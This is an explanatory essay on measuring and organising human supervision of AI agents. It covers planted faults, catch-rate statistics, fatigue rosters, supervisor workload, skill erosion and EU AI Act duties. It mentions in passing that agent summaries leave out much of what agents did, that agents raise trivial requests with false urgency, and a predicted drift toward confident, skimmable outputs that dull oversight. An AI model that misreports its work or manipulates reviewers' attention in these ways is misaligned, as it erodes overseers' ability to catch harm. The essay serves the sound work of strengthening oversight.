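A company can test its supervisors by planting harmless faults in an agent's work and counting how many they catch. Without such a test, it would take longer to learn how many real faults they would stop, even if they are present, rested and well informed, because real faults are rare and the ones supervisors miss may not be discovered for months. Railways and airports have tested people in similar ways for years.

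### Surprise tests on the railways

American railways must test whether their crews follow the operating rules. In one common test, a railway officer puts a banner across the track where trains must run at restricted speed, and checks whether the driver stops short of it. In another, the officer sets a signal to "stop" when the crew has no reason to expect it. Federal rules on certifying drivers generally require railways to give each driver at least one unannounced test a year.

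The rule on test programmes, 49 CFR 217.9, leaves most of the details to the railways. According to the text on FindLaw, each railway must write down which tests it uses, what they are for, and how and how often it carries them out. Officers record the employee's name and the date, time, place and result of every test. The programme must concentrate on the rules whose violation causes the most accidents. The larger freight railways compare their test results with their accident records every quarter and adjust the tests to match.

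The Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Operating Rules* (2008) introduced much of this, at a time when human factors caused 38 per cent of train accidents. About half of those accidents involved operating rules that the agency singled out for closer attention. A company testing an agent's supervisors could likewise start from its own accidents.

These tests can miss a lot. A driver who stops for a banner in the early afternoon may still fall asleep at 4 a.m., and the collisions at Anding, Macdona and Hoxie all happened before dawn. The rule calls for tests under the railway's "various operating conditions" but sets no number for night tests. The reviews count the tests each officer has done, so a busy officer can raise the count with easy ones. Crews can also warn each other when they see an officer beside the line.

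One test a year also reveals little about any one driver. A driver who stops for only half the banners has an even chance of passing, and one who fails one test in four on average could still pass ten years in a row. The results are more useful for showing which rules a railway's crews tend to break.

### False weapons in real luggage

Airports test their baggage screeners much more often. Threat image projection adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was projected. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the projected image. The system also notifies screeners when they miss a projected item (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

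The best evidence on these tests comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Buser and colleagues first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. The usual measure is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck.

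About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, need at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. The number of images required rose as the screeners improved, because scores differ little when nearly everyone catches about 90 per cent.

A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, gives the reliability for other numbers of tests. If a set of tests has reliability r, a set k times as long has reliability

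kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 20 images instead of 100, k is 0.2 and the reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.32. If people who supervise agents differ from each other about as much as these screeners did, roughly two thirds of the variation in their scores after 20 planted faults would be due to luck. A company should not rank its supervisors on such scores.

Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50 per cent better odds of finding the real item. That is the difference between finding 79 per cent of the items, the average in these tests, and finding about 85 per cent. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected images than of the real items, so the scores are better for comparing screeners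 than for predicting how many real items they will find.

It is less clear that planted targets make people better at the job. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports using projection detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen the images.

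### Why people miss rare faults

Airports project false weapons partly because people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

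Experts also miss more cancers when cancers are rare. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed specialists the same cancers in two settings. The specialists missed 30 per cent of them during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12 per cent when cancers were common.

Detection can fall much further for extremely rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players have less reason to be careful than someone looking after a company's customer records, so the exact figures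 may not apply to that kind of work.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. Small studies tended to find the largest shifts in criterion, so the average shift may be exaggerated. A clearer display mainly improves sensitivity, so it is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

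Replacing routine prompts with an automatic check saves the supervisor's attention, but also removes most of the faults the supervisor would have seen. Suppose 50 of the 2,400 irreversible actions in 100 nights of the overnight run are harmful. A supervisor who reviews all 2,400 finds a harmful one in about every 48 reviews, or one every second night. If a classifier first blocks 89 per cent of the harmful actions, five or six remain, and the supervisor sees one about every 18 nights, or once in about 430 reviews.

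The classifier is still worth having. A supervisor working alone who catches 60 per cent of the 50 harmful actions lets 20 through. With the classifier, fewer than four get through even if the supervisor's catch rate falls to 30 per cent. But the number of harmful actions the supervisor stops in 100 nights drops from 30 to fewer than two, which is too few to judge from real faults whether the supervisor is still effective.

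### Planting faults in an agent's work

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's swapped-prompt study were planted faults. Each tester saw only one, so the results could be used to estimate the group's catch rate but not any one person's. Mitchell and colleagues propose routinely planting known errors in agents' work. Supervisors who miss one would get a break, a different task or more training. They did not test the idea, so a company adopting it has to draw on evidence from airports and laboratory experiments.

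The faults should come from real incidents and near misses. A company moving customer accounts might plant a refund the agent ignored, an email addressed to 4,000 customers instead of 40, a deletion with no backup, and a claim that tests passed when nobody ran them.

Planted faults need variety because practice with one kind may not help with another. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people searched for a rare T or O among similar shapes. When all the planted targets were Ts, for example, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. In another experiment, four in five planted targets were the same letter. Detection rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent for that letter but only from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent for the other, and the smaller rise could be chance. Eye tracking suggested that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had met most often. Similarly,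 a supervisor who meets only planted deletions may look for deletions and overlook refunds.

Approving a planted fault must do no harm. In the overnight run, the software could add one false item to the morning list of 24 irreversible actions, and approving it would run no command. Reviewing the item would take 5 minutes, adding about 4 per cent to the supervisor's 2 hours. If the software plants a fault in finished work, such as a wrong balance, it should do so in a copy that nobody can release. The agent should not see the supervisor's correction, because it may respond to a mistake it did not make.

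One false item in 25 is 4 per cent, close to the 2.9 per cent at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. In the laboratory experiments with two letters, a quarter of the searches contained planted targets. One planted fault a night may therefore do little to make the supervisor more alert, and the better reason to plant it is to measure the catch rate.

The software should plant faults at random times. If the supervisor is on duty all night, the second half of the shift should have as many planted faults as the first, because Anthropic's testers caught less as their sessions went on. Random timing also makes it fair to compare early results with late ones.

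Feedback should come as soon as the supervisor has decided, and should show the evidence that revealed the fault. In the letter experiments, people got better at finding the less frequently planted letter only if they received feedback. But feedback can make the prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in people's criterion when feedback followed every search, probably because it kept confirming that nothing was there. The software should therefore give feedback on planted faults, but not every time the supervisor approves a harmless action.

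The system also needs to make clear when a fault is real, because a supervisor who thinks an emergency is a drill may respond too slowly. Buser and colleagues mention the opposite risk, that a screener will assume a bag is safe after learning that it contains no projected image. A message telling the supervisor that an action was not a test should therefore never imply that the action is safe.

Test results should be kept separate from discipline. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or punish people for their scores. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers may reuse this kind of monitoring in performance reviews. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people are judged by it. Supervisors and their trainer could see individual results, while managers see only the totals for each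 type of fault and time of night. If nearly everyone misses the planted refund, the problem is probably in the display, and punishing the supervisors won't fix it.

### How many planted faults are enough

A perfect score on a few planted faults proves less than it seems to. If a supervisor catches each fault with probability p, the chance of catching all n of them is p multiplied by itself n times. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the lowest catch rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

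lower 95 per cent bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted faults, all caught | Lower bound on the catch rate | Time needed at one fault per shift and five shifts a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 1 week |
| 14 | 81% | 3 weeks |
| 29 | 90% | 6 weeks |
| 59 | 95% | 12 weeks |

A single miss reduces the lower bound on a supervisor's catch rate from 81 per cent to about 70 in a test of 14 faults, and from 90 per cent to about 85 in a test of 29. A supervisor who really catches 95 per cent of faults has only a 49 per cent chance of catching 14 in a row, and a 23 per cent chance of catching 29. A company that treats any miss as a failure will therefore fail most of its good supervisors within six weeks.

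A week is enough to find out that a supervisor is catching very few faults, though confirming that one is excellent takes months. If a supervisor misses five planted faults in a row, the same calculation rules out a catch rate above about 45 per cent.

Combining several people's results is quicker but can hide one person's poor results. Ten supervisors with one planted fault per shift produce 140 results in 14 shifts. If they catch 126, the group's catch rate is 90 per cent. That could mean everyone misses a fault now and then, or that nine people caught all of theirs and the tenth caught none. Small differences between supervisors are mostly luck, but someone should still check for a result as extreme as the tenth person's.

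The formula also assumes that the catch rate stays the same all night. Fourteen catches before midnight are not evidence that the supervisor would catch a fault at 4 a.m. A company that relies on the supervisor in both halves of the night needs 14 planted faults in each half, which takes 28 shifts at one fault per shift.

False alarms need counting too, because a supervisor who rejects everything will catch every planted fault. Over 14 nights of the overnight run, the supervisor also decides on 336 real irreversible actions. If they reject 34 that were harmless, the false alarm rate is about 10 per cent, and the agent loses much useful work.

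### Measures that mislead

Companies often have other figures that are easier to collect, but each can look good when supervision is poor.

| Measure | Why it misleads |
|---|---|
| Approval rate | A supervisor who rejects the worst 3 per cent of actions and one who rejects 3 per cent at random both approve 97 per cent. |
| Response time alone | A slow reviewer may be testing the wrong case or making coffee, and a fast one may know the command well. |
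| Clicks and keystrokes | In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers who fixed silent defects spent more of their time not typing. |
| Stated confidence | Most of the programmers who missed a defect were confident in the code. |
| Real faults reported | A low number may mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that the supervisor misses them. |

Changes in these figures are more informative than their level. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for supervisors who disagree with the agent less over time, and for those who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These patterns can help a company decide when to plant more faults. They can't replace the catch rate, since a supervisor may disagree less because the agent is making fewer mistakes.

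### Making planted faults realistic

Supervisors may learn to recognise the planted faults instead of looking for real ones, as has happened at airports. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34 per cent of the images to be unrealistic, with a much higher share for loose items in trays (65 per cent) than for bags (8 per cent). In some images, a weapon seemed to pass through another object. In others, it lay where no terrorist would put it; one example was a gun on top of a small purse.

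Unrealistic images are probably easier to catch, so they make the scores too high. Faults planted in an agent's work could have similar giveaways, such as an email to every customer in a run that has nothing to do with customers. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more weapons into cluttered bags, where they look more natural, while keeping some in trays so that screeners still check the trays. A company could similarly hide most of its planted faults in long, complicated changes and put a few in simple ones. Before using the planted faults, it could mix them with faults from past runs and ask experienced supervisors to pick them out.

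Even realistic faults become familiar. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least a tenth of its images every year, but screeners' scores still rose over the four years. They may have become better at finding weapons or at remembering the images, and the data could not separate the two. One precaution is to keep some planted faults out of training. Apollo Research similarly tested Anthropic's improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

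Planted faults could reduce supervisors' trust in their employer, because few people like an employer trying to trick them. Supervisors should know that planted faults exist, what the company does with the results and who can see them, but not when the next fault will come. The airport screeners knew that the system was measuring them, and their scores still predicted their performance on covert tests. Keeping the practice secret would gain little, and supervisors would discover it as soon as they caught a planted fault and received the feedback.

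The hardest objection to answer is that real faults differ from planted ones. A company can plant only the kinds of fault it has thought of, so a catch rate of 90 per cent on those may not hold for a new kind. Buser and colleagues argue that airports should keep their covert tests, which also cover bag searches and pat-downs. The equivalent for an agent is to plant the problem in the material it works on. A colleague could create a test customer whose refund appears in an unusual place in the old system and, if the agent gets it wrong, see whether anyone notices.

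The company should also count the real faults that are found later. If supervisors stopped six real faults in a year and customers found another six that supervisors had approved, the supervisors caught at most 50 per cent of the real faults, even if they caught every planted one.

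## Setting hours, workload, training and authority

A supervisor's catch rate can fall because they are short of sleep, responsible for too many agents, out of practice, or afraid of the consequences of stopping useful work. These causes are unrelated to the screen, and only the employer can change most of them.

### Why an alerter can't fix a roster

An alarm can wake a tired driver, but the driver is still tired afterwards. The NTSB wrote of the collision at Red Oak that alerters "do not mitigate fatigue", so its investigators also asked why both crew members were asleep just before seven in the morning.

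The day before, the crew had worked from 4:30 a.m. to 2:30 p.m. They then had 12 hours off before starting again at 2:31 a.m. That was long enough for a full night's sleep, but only if they went to bed in the afternoon. The driver had probably slept at night for most of that week, and the body takes several days to adjust to a new pattern. Start times had also been irregular for weeks. On three consecutive days in April, the conductor started at 2:16 p.m., 10:15 p.m. and 4:40 p.m. A company that counted only hours off duty would have found nothing wrong with the crew's last break.

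Both crew members also had several risk factors for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which the airway repeatedly closes and interrupts sleep. Neither had ever had a sleep study, so nobody knows whether they had it. The railway offered a voluntary course that advised people at risk to see a doctor, but only 239 of about 20,000 eligible employees had taken it. The NTSB recommended compulsory yearly training and medical screening. The Federal Railroad Administration had by then dropped a planned rule on medical fitness because of the cost to railways.

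Some railways use biomathematical models, which predict tiredness from working hours and opportunities to sleep. The NTSB warned that these models describe an average healthy person and may leave out monotony, workload and caffeine. A company can use them to compare two rosters, but not to judge whether a particular person is fit to work tonight. A supervisor kept awake by a newborn baby would get the same score as a colleague on the same roster who had slept for eight hours.

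### Why the second person failed too

A freight train's conductor can apply the emergency brake if the driver doesn't. At Red Oak, the driver of a passing passenger train saw someone reclining on the conductor's side of the cab 47 minutes before the collision. The conductor had worked the same shift as the driver the day before and had an equally short night. At Hoxie, both crew members were asleep too, and at Hinton, the conductor was as short of sleep as the driver.

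Accident reports can't show how often a second person helps, but a calculation shows how much a shared roster can reduce the benefit. Suppose each of two supervisors is asleep at the critical moment on one night in 20. If their lapses are unrelated, both are asleep on one night in 400. If they share a roster, and there is an even chance that when one is asleep the other is too, both are asleep on one night in 40.

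A second reviewer of an agent's work is independent enough to help if they work different hours from the first, look at evidence that doesn't come from the agent, and decide before seeing the first reviewer's decision. They also shouldn't gain from an approval. Mitchell and colleagues call this role separation, and it rules out a colleague whose own deadline depends on the agent finishing.

A company can use planted faults to measure how independent two reviewers are. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 of 50 planted faults. If their misses are unrelated, about 8 faults will get past both of them. If 15 get past both, the second reviewer has raised the catch rate only from 60 to 70 per cent, and the company might do better to choose a second reviewer who knows a different part of the system.

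### Watches, on-call nights and handover

There is little direct evidence on how long a person can usefully watch an agent. Mackworth's observers got worse within half an hour and Anthropic's testers within 50 prompts, but neither group was doing quite this job. An hour or two of watching followed by a break is a cautious starting point, which the company can adjust once it has enough planted-fault results to compare early and late hours.

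The agent in the overnight run takes 75 actions during a monitor's 15-minute break, so someone else has to take over or the system has to hold any irreversible actions. The break should also be restful. A study of Anthropic staff, quoted by Hochstein (2026) in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, found that a break from managing agents "typically looks like jumping into a meeting".

If someone has to be awake all night, they should work several nights in a row with the same start time instead of alternating between days and nights. Alertness is usually lowest between 3 and 5 a.m., so a company with two people available should overlap their shifts then, if it can.

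Being on call at home is easier on people if calls are rare. The roster should count calls as well as nights, since a week with ten calls is much harder than a week with one. Someone woken at 3 a.m. should only have to decide whether the agent stays stopped. If the call lasts more than an hour, another person should take the next morning's 2 hours of decisions on irreversible actions. Supervisors also need to be able to say, without losing pay or standing, that they are too tired to work, because no model or camera will reliably detect their fatigue.

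The outgoing supervisor should write the handover note, because an agent's own summary leaves out most of what it did. The note should cover the task, any departures from the plan, actions awaiting a decision, the permissions in force, and anything the writer is unsure about. These uncertainties are the easiest item to leave out and the hardest for the next supervisor to reconstruct. A paid overlap of 15 to 30 minutes would also let the incoming supervisor see what the agent is doing, just as the plant operators Bainbridge described checked on their plant before their shifts.

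### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study the control of several robots by one person use an estimate called fan-out:

fan-out = (time an agent can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

In the overnight run, each agent reaches an irreversible action every 20 minutes on average, and the supervisor takes 5 minutes to decide on it. If the agent waits for each decision, the fan-out is 20 ÷ 5 + 1, or 5. The added 1 is the agent the supervisor is currently dealing with. While the supervisor spends 5 minutes on each of four agents, the fifth works alone for 20 minutes.

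This works only if the agents take turns. If all five ask at once, the last waits 20 minutes and the average wait is 10. If requests arrive at random, the average wait falls between these extremes. The table uses a standard queueing model, which treats the 20 minutes and the 5 minutes as averages around which actual times vary randomly, and assumes that an agent does nothing while it waits.

| Agents | Share of the supervisor's time spent deciding | Average wait before a decision starts | Work done, compared with one agent |
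|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | None | 1.0 |
| 2 | 38% | 1 minute | 1.9 |
| 3 | 55% | 2 minutes | 2.7 |
| 5 | 80% | 6 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 97% | 16 minutes | 4.8 |

Five agents therefore do the work of four, and eight do the work of fewer than five. The fan-out estimate is also too high because it ignores the time a monitor needs to remember what each agent was doing. If that takes 2 minutes, each intervention lasts 7 minutes and the fan-out falls to 3.9.

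The formula also counts only the requests that agents make. A supervisor at full capacity has no time to look for a fault that no agent has raised, or to take a break. The formula also treats the agents as separate jobs, although agents that work together can fail through their interactions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes among these failures oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". For runs like this one, two or three agents per supervisor is a more realistic limit than five.

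Anthropic's staff are well past that limit, judging by how much their agents write. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. According to Hochstein, someone in finance and accounting would need 43 hours to read a week's output from their agents at 250 words a minute. Someone in engineering and research would need 424 hours, more than the 168 in a week.

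Managing agents has become a job in itself. At Anthropic, its share of employees' interactive sessions with Claude rose from 10 to 22 per cent, and in the infrastructure group it was 29 per cent, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These are shares of sessions, not of the working day, and Anthropic's employees probably use agents more than almost anyone, so the figures are more useful to other companies as a warning than as an estimate of their present workload.

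Agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that has stopped at a safe point usually does little harm by waiting, but a supervisor who cuts each 5-minute review to 1 minute to clear the queue may approve something that can't be undone.

Ranking the requests in the queue would help more. One Anthropic engineer complained that agents raise trivial requests with the same urgency as serious ones. The software should rank each request by how much damage the action could do and whether anyone can reverse it, and ignore how urgent the agent makes it sound.

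### Whether overseeing agents erodes skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. To judge an agent's work, a person has to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing and be willing to doubt it. People keep these abilities by looking for evidence and solving problems themselves, and an agent gives them fewer chances to do so.

They add that the damage could compound, because developers often train models on people's reactions. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make later supervisors less careful. This is a prediction, and they present no measurements of it.

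There is some evidence for the loss of skill, though not yet from people who supervise agents. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced, but in only 22 per cent afterwards when they worked without it. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

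People also learn less when an AI helps them, at least in the short run. In an experiment that the Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin published in 2026, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, and those without one scored 67 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. This is weaker evidence, because brain activity during a task doesn't measure what someone can do later.

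The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues supports half of the argument. Skilled programmers caught more of the silent defects, so a supervisor who lost skill would probably miss more. If using AI agents eroded people's judgement, programmers with more experience of them might have caught fewer defects, but experience made no measurable difference. The experiment was small and could have missed a moderate effect.

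Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. This difference makes the new job harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. Experienced Claude Code users do interrupt the agent more often than new users. The safest approach is to measure loss of skill and treat it as likely enough to justify inexpensive precautions.

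Mitchell and colleagues mostly propose changes to people's jobs. Supervisors would regularly do the underlying work without AI, move between assisted and unassisted tasks, and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping. Breaks and shifts would limit fatigue, and only people who understand the work would oversee it. The researchers did not test these measures together. Half a day of unaided work every two weeks takes 5 per cent of a supervisor's time, and manual work already scheduled during runs can provide some of it. If the company also sets supervisors a comparable task every few months and records the results, it will find out whether their skills are declining.

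Training only helps if a company has people to train. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent after early 2025. Hochstein points out that an industry without junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Bainbridge earlier raised the same worry about plant operators.

### Who can stop the agent, and who is blamed

A supervisor needs permission to stop the agent without first proving that something is wrong. Suppose each stop loses 1 hour of work and a harmful action takes 100 hours to put right. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1 per cent. If the supervisor stops the agent 20 times at a 5 per cent chance of harm, about 19 of the stops will be unnecessary, but the 20 stops together will lose 20 hours of work and save about 100 hours of repairs.

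A manager who sees only the 19 unnecessary stops may conclude that the supervisor is too nervous. The supervisor will then wait for stronger evidence, and the one harmful action in 20 may get through. A company should therefore judge a stop by what the supervisor knew at the time. It also shouldn't set an output target for the agents and expect the same supervisor to slow them down. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets. One employee in Anthropic's study described an "eternal pressure" to work as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. A supervisor who feels that pressure may hesitate to press stop even if the rules allow it.

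The person who approved a harmful action is the easiest to blame afterwards. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. Whether the blame is fair depends on what the supervisor could have done. A supervisor who had 5 minutes, the right evidence and the power to refuse can reasonably answer for the decision, but if they were approving 300 prompts an hour, the responsibility lies with whoever designed the job.

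When a supervisor makes an error, it helps to ask whether a competent colleague would have done the same. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, so if a company disciplined one of them, the next person in the job would probably approve it too. To judge a real error this way, the company needs a record of what was on the screen, how long the supervisor had to decide, and how many other decisions they made in that hour.

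### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these choices legal duties, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who gets credit. An agent that moves customer accounts between databases would usually not be classed as high-risk, but the same agent usually would be if it were used to sort job applications.

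Article 14 applies mainly to the company that builds the system. The text published in 2024 requires the builder to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and override it, and they must stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

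Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. It must also follow the builder's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace.

Neither article applies yet. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted in May postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

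The two articles set no maximum time on watch, no minimum break and no limit on how many agents one person may oversee. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules list what overseers must be able to do, with no assessment of whether anyone realistically can. Technical standards may eventually fill in some of the detail, but European standards bodies missed two deadlines for them. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.
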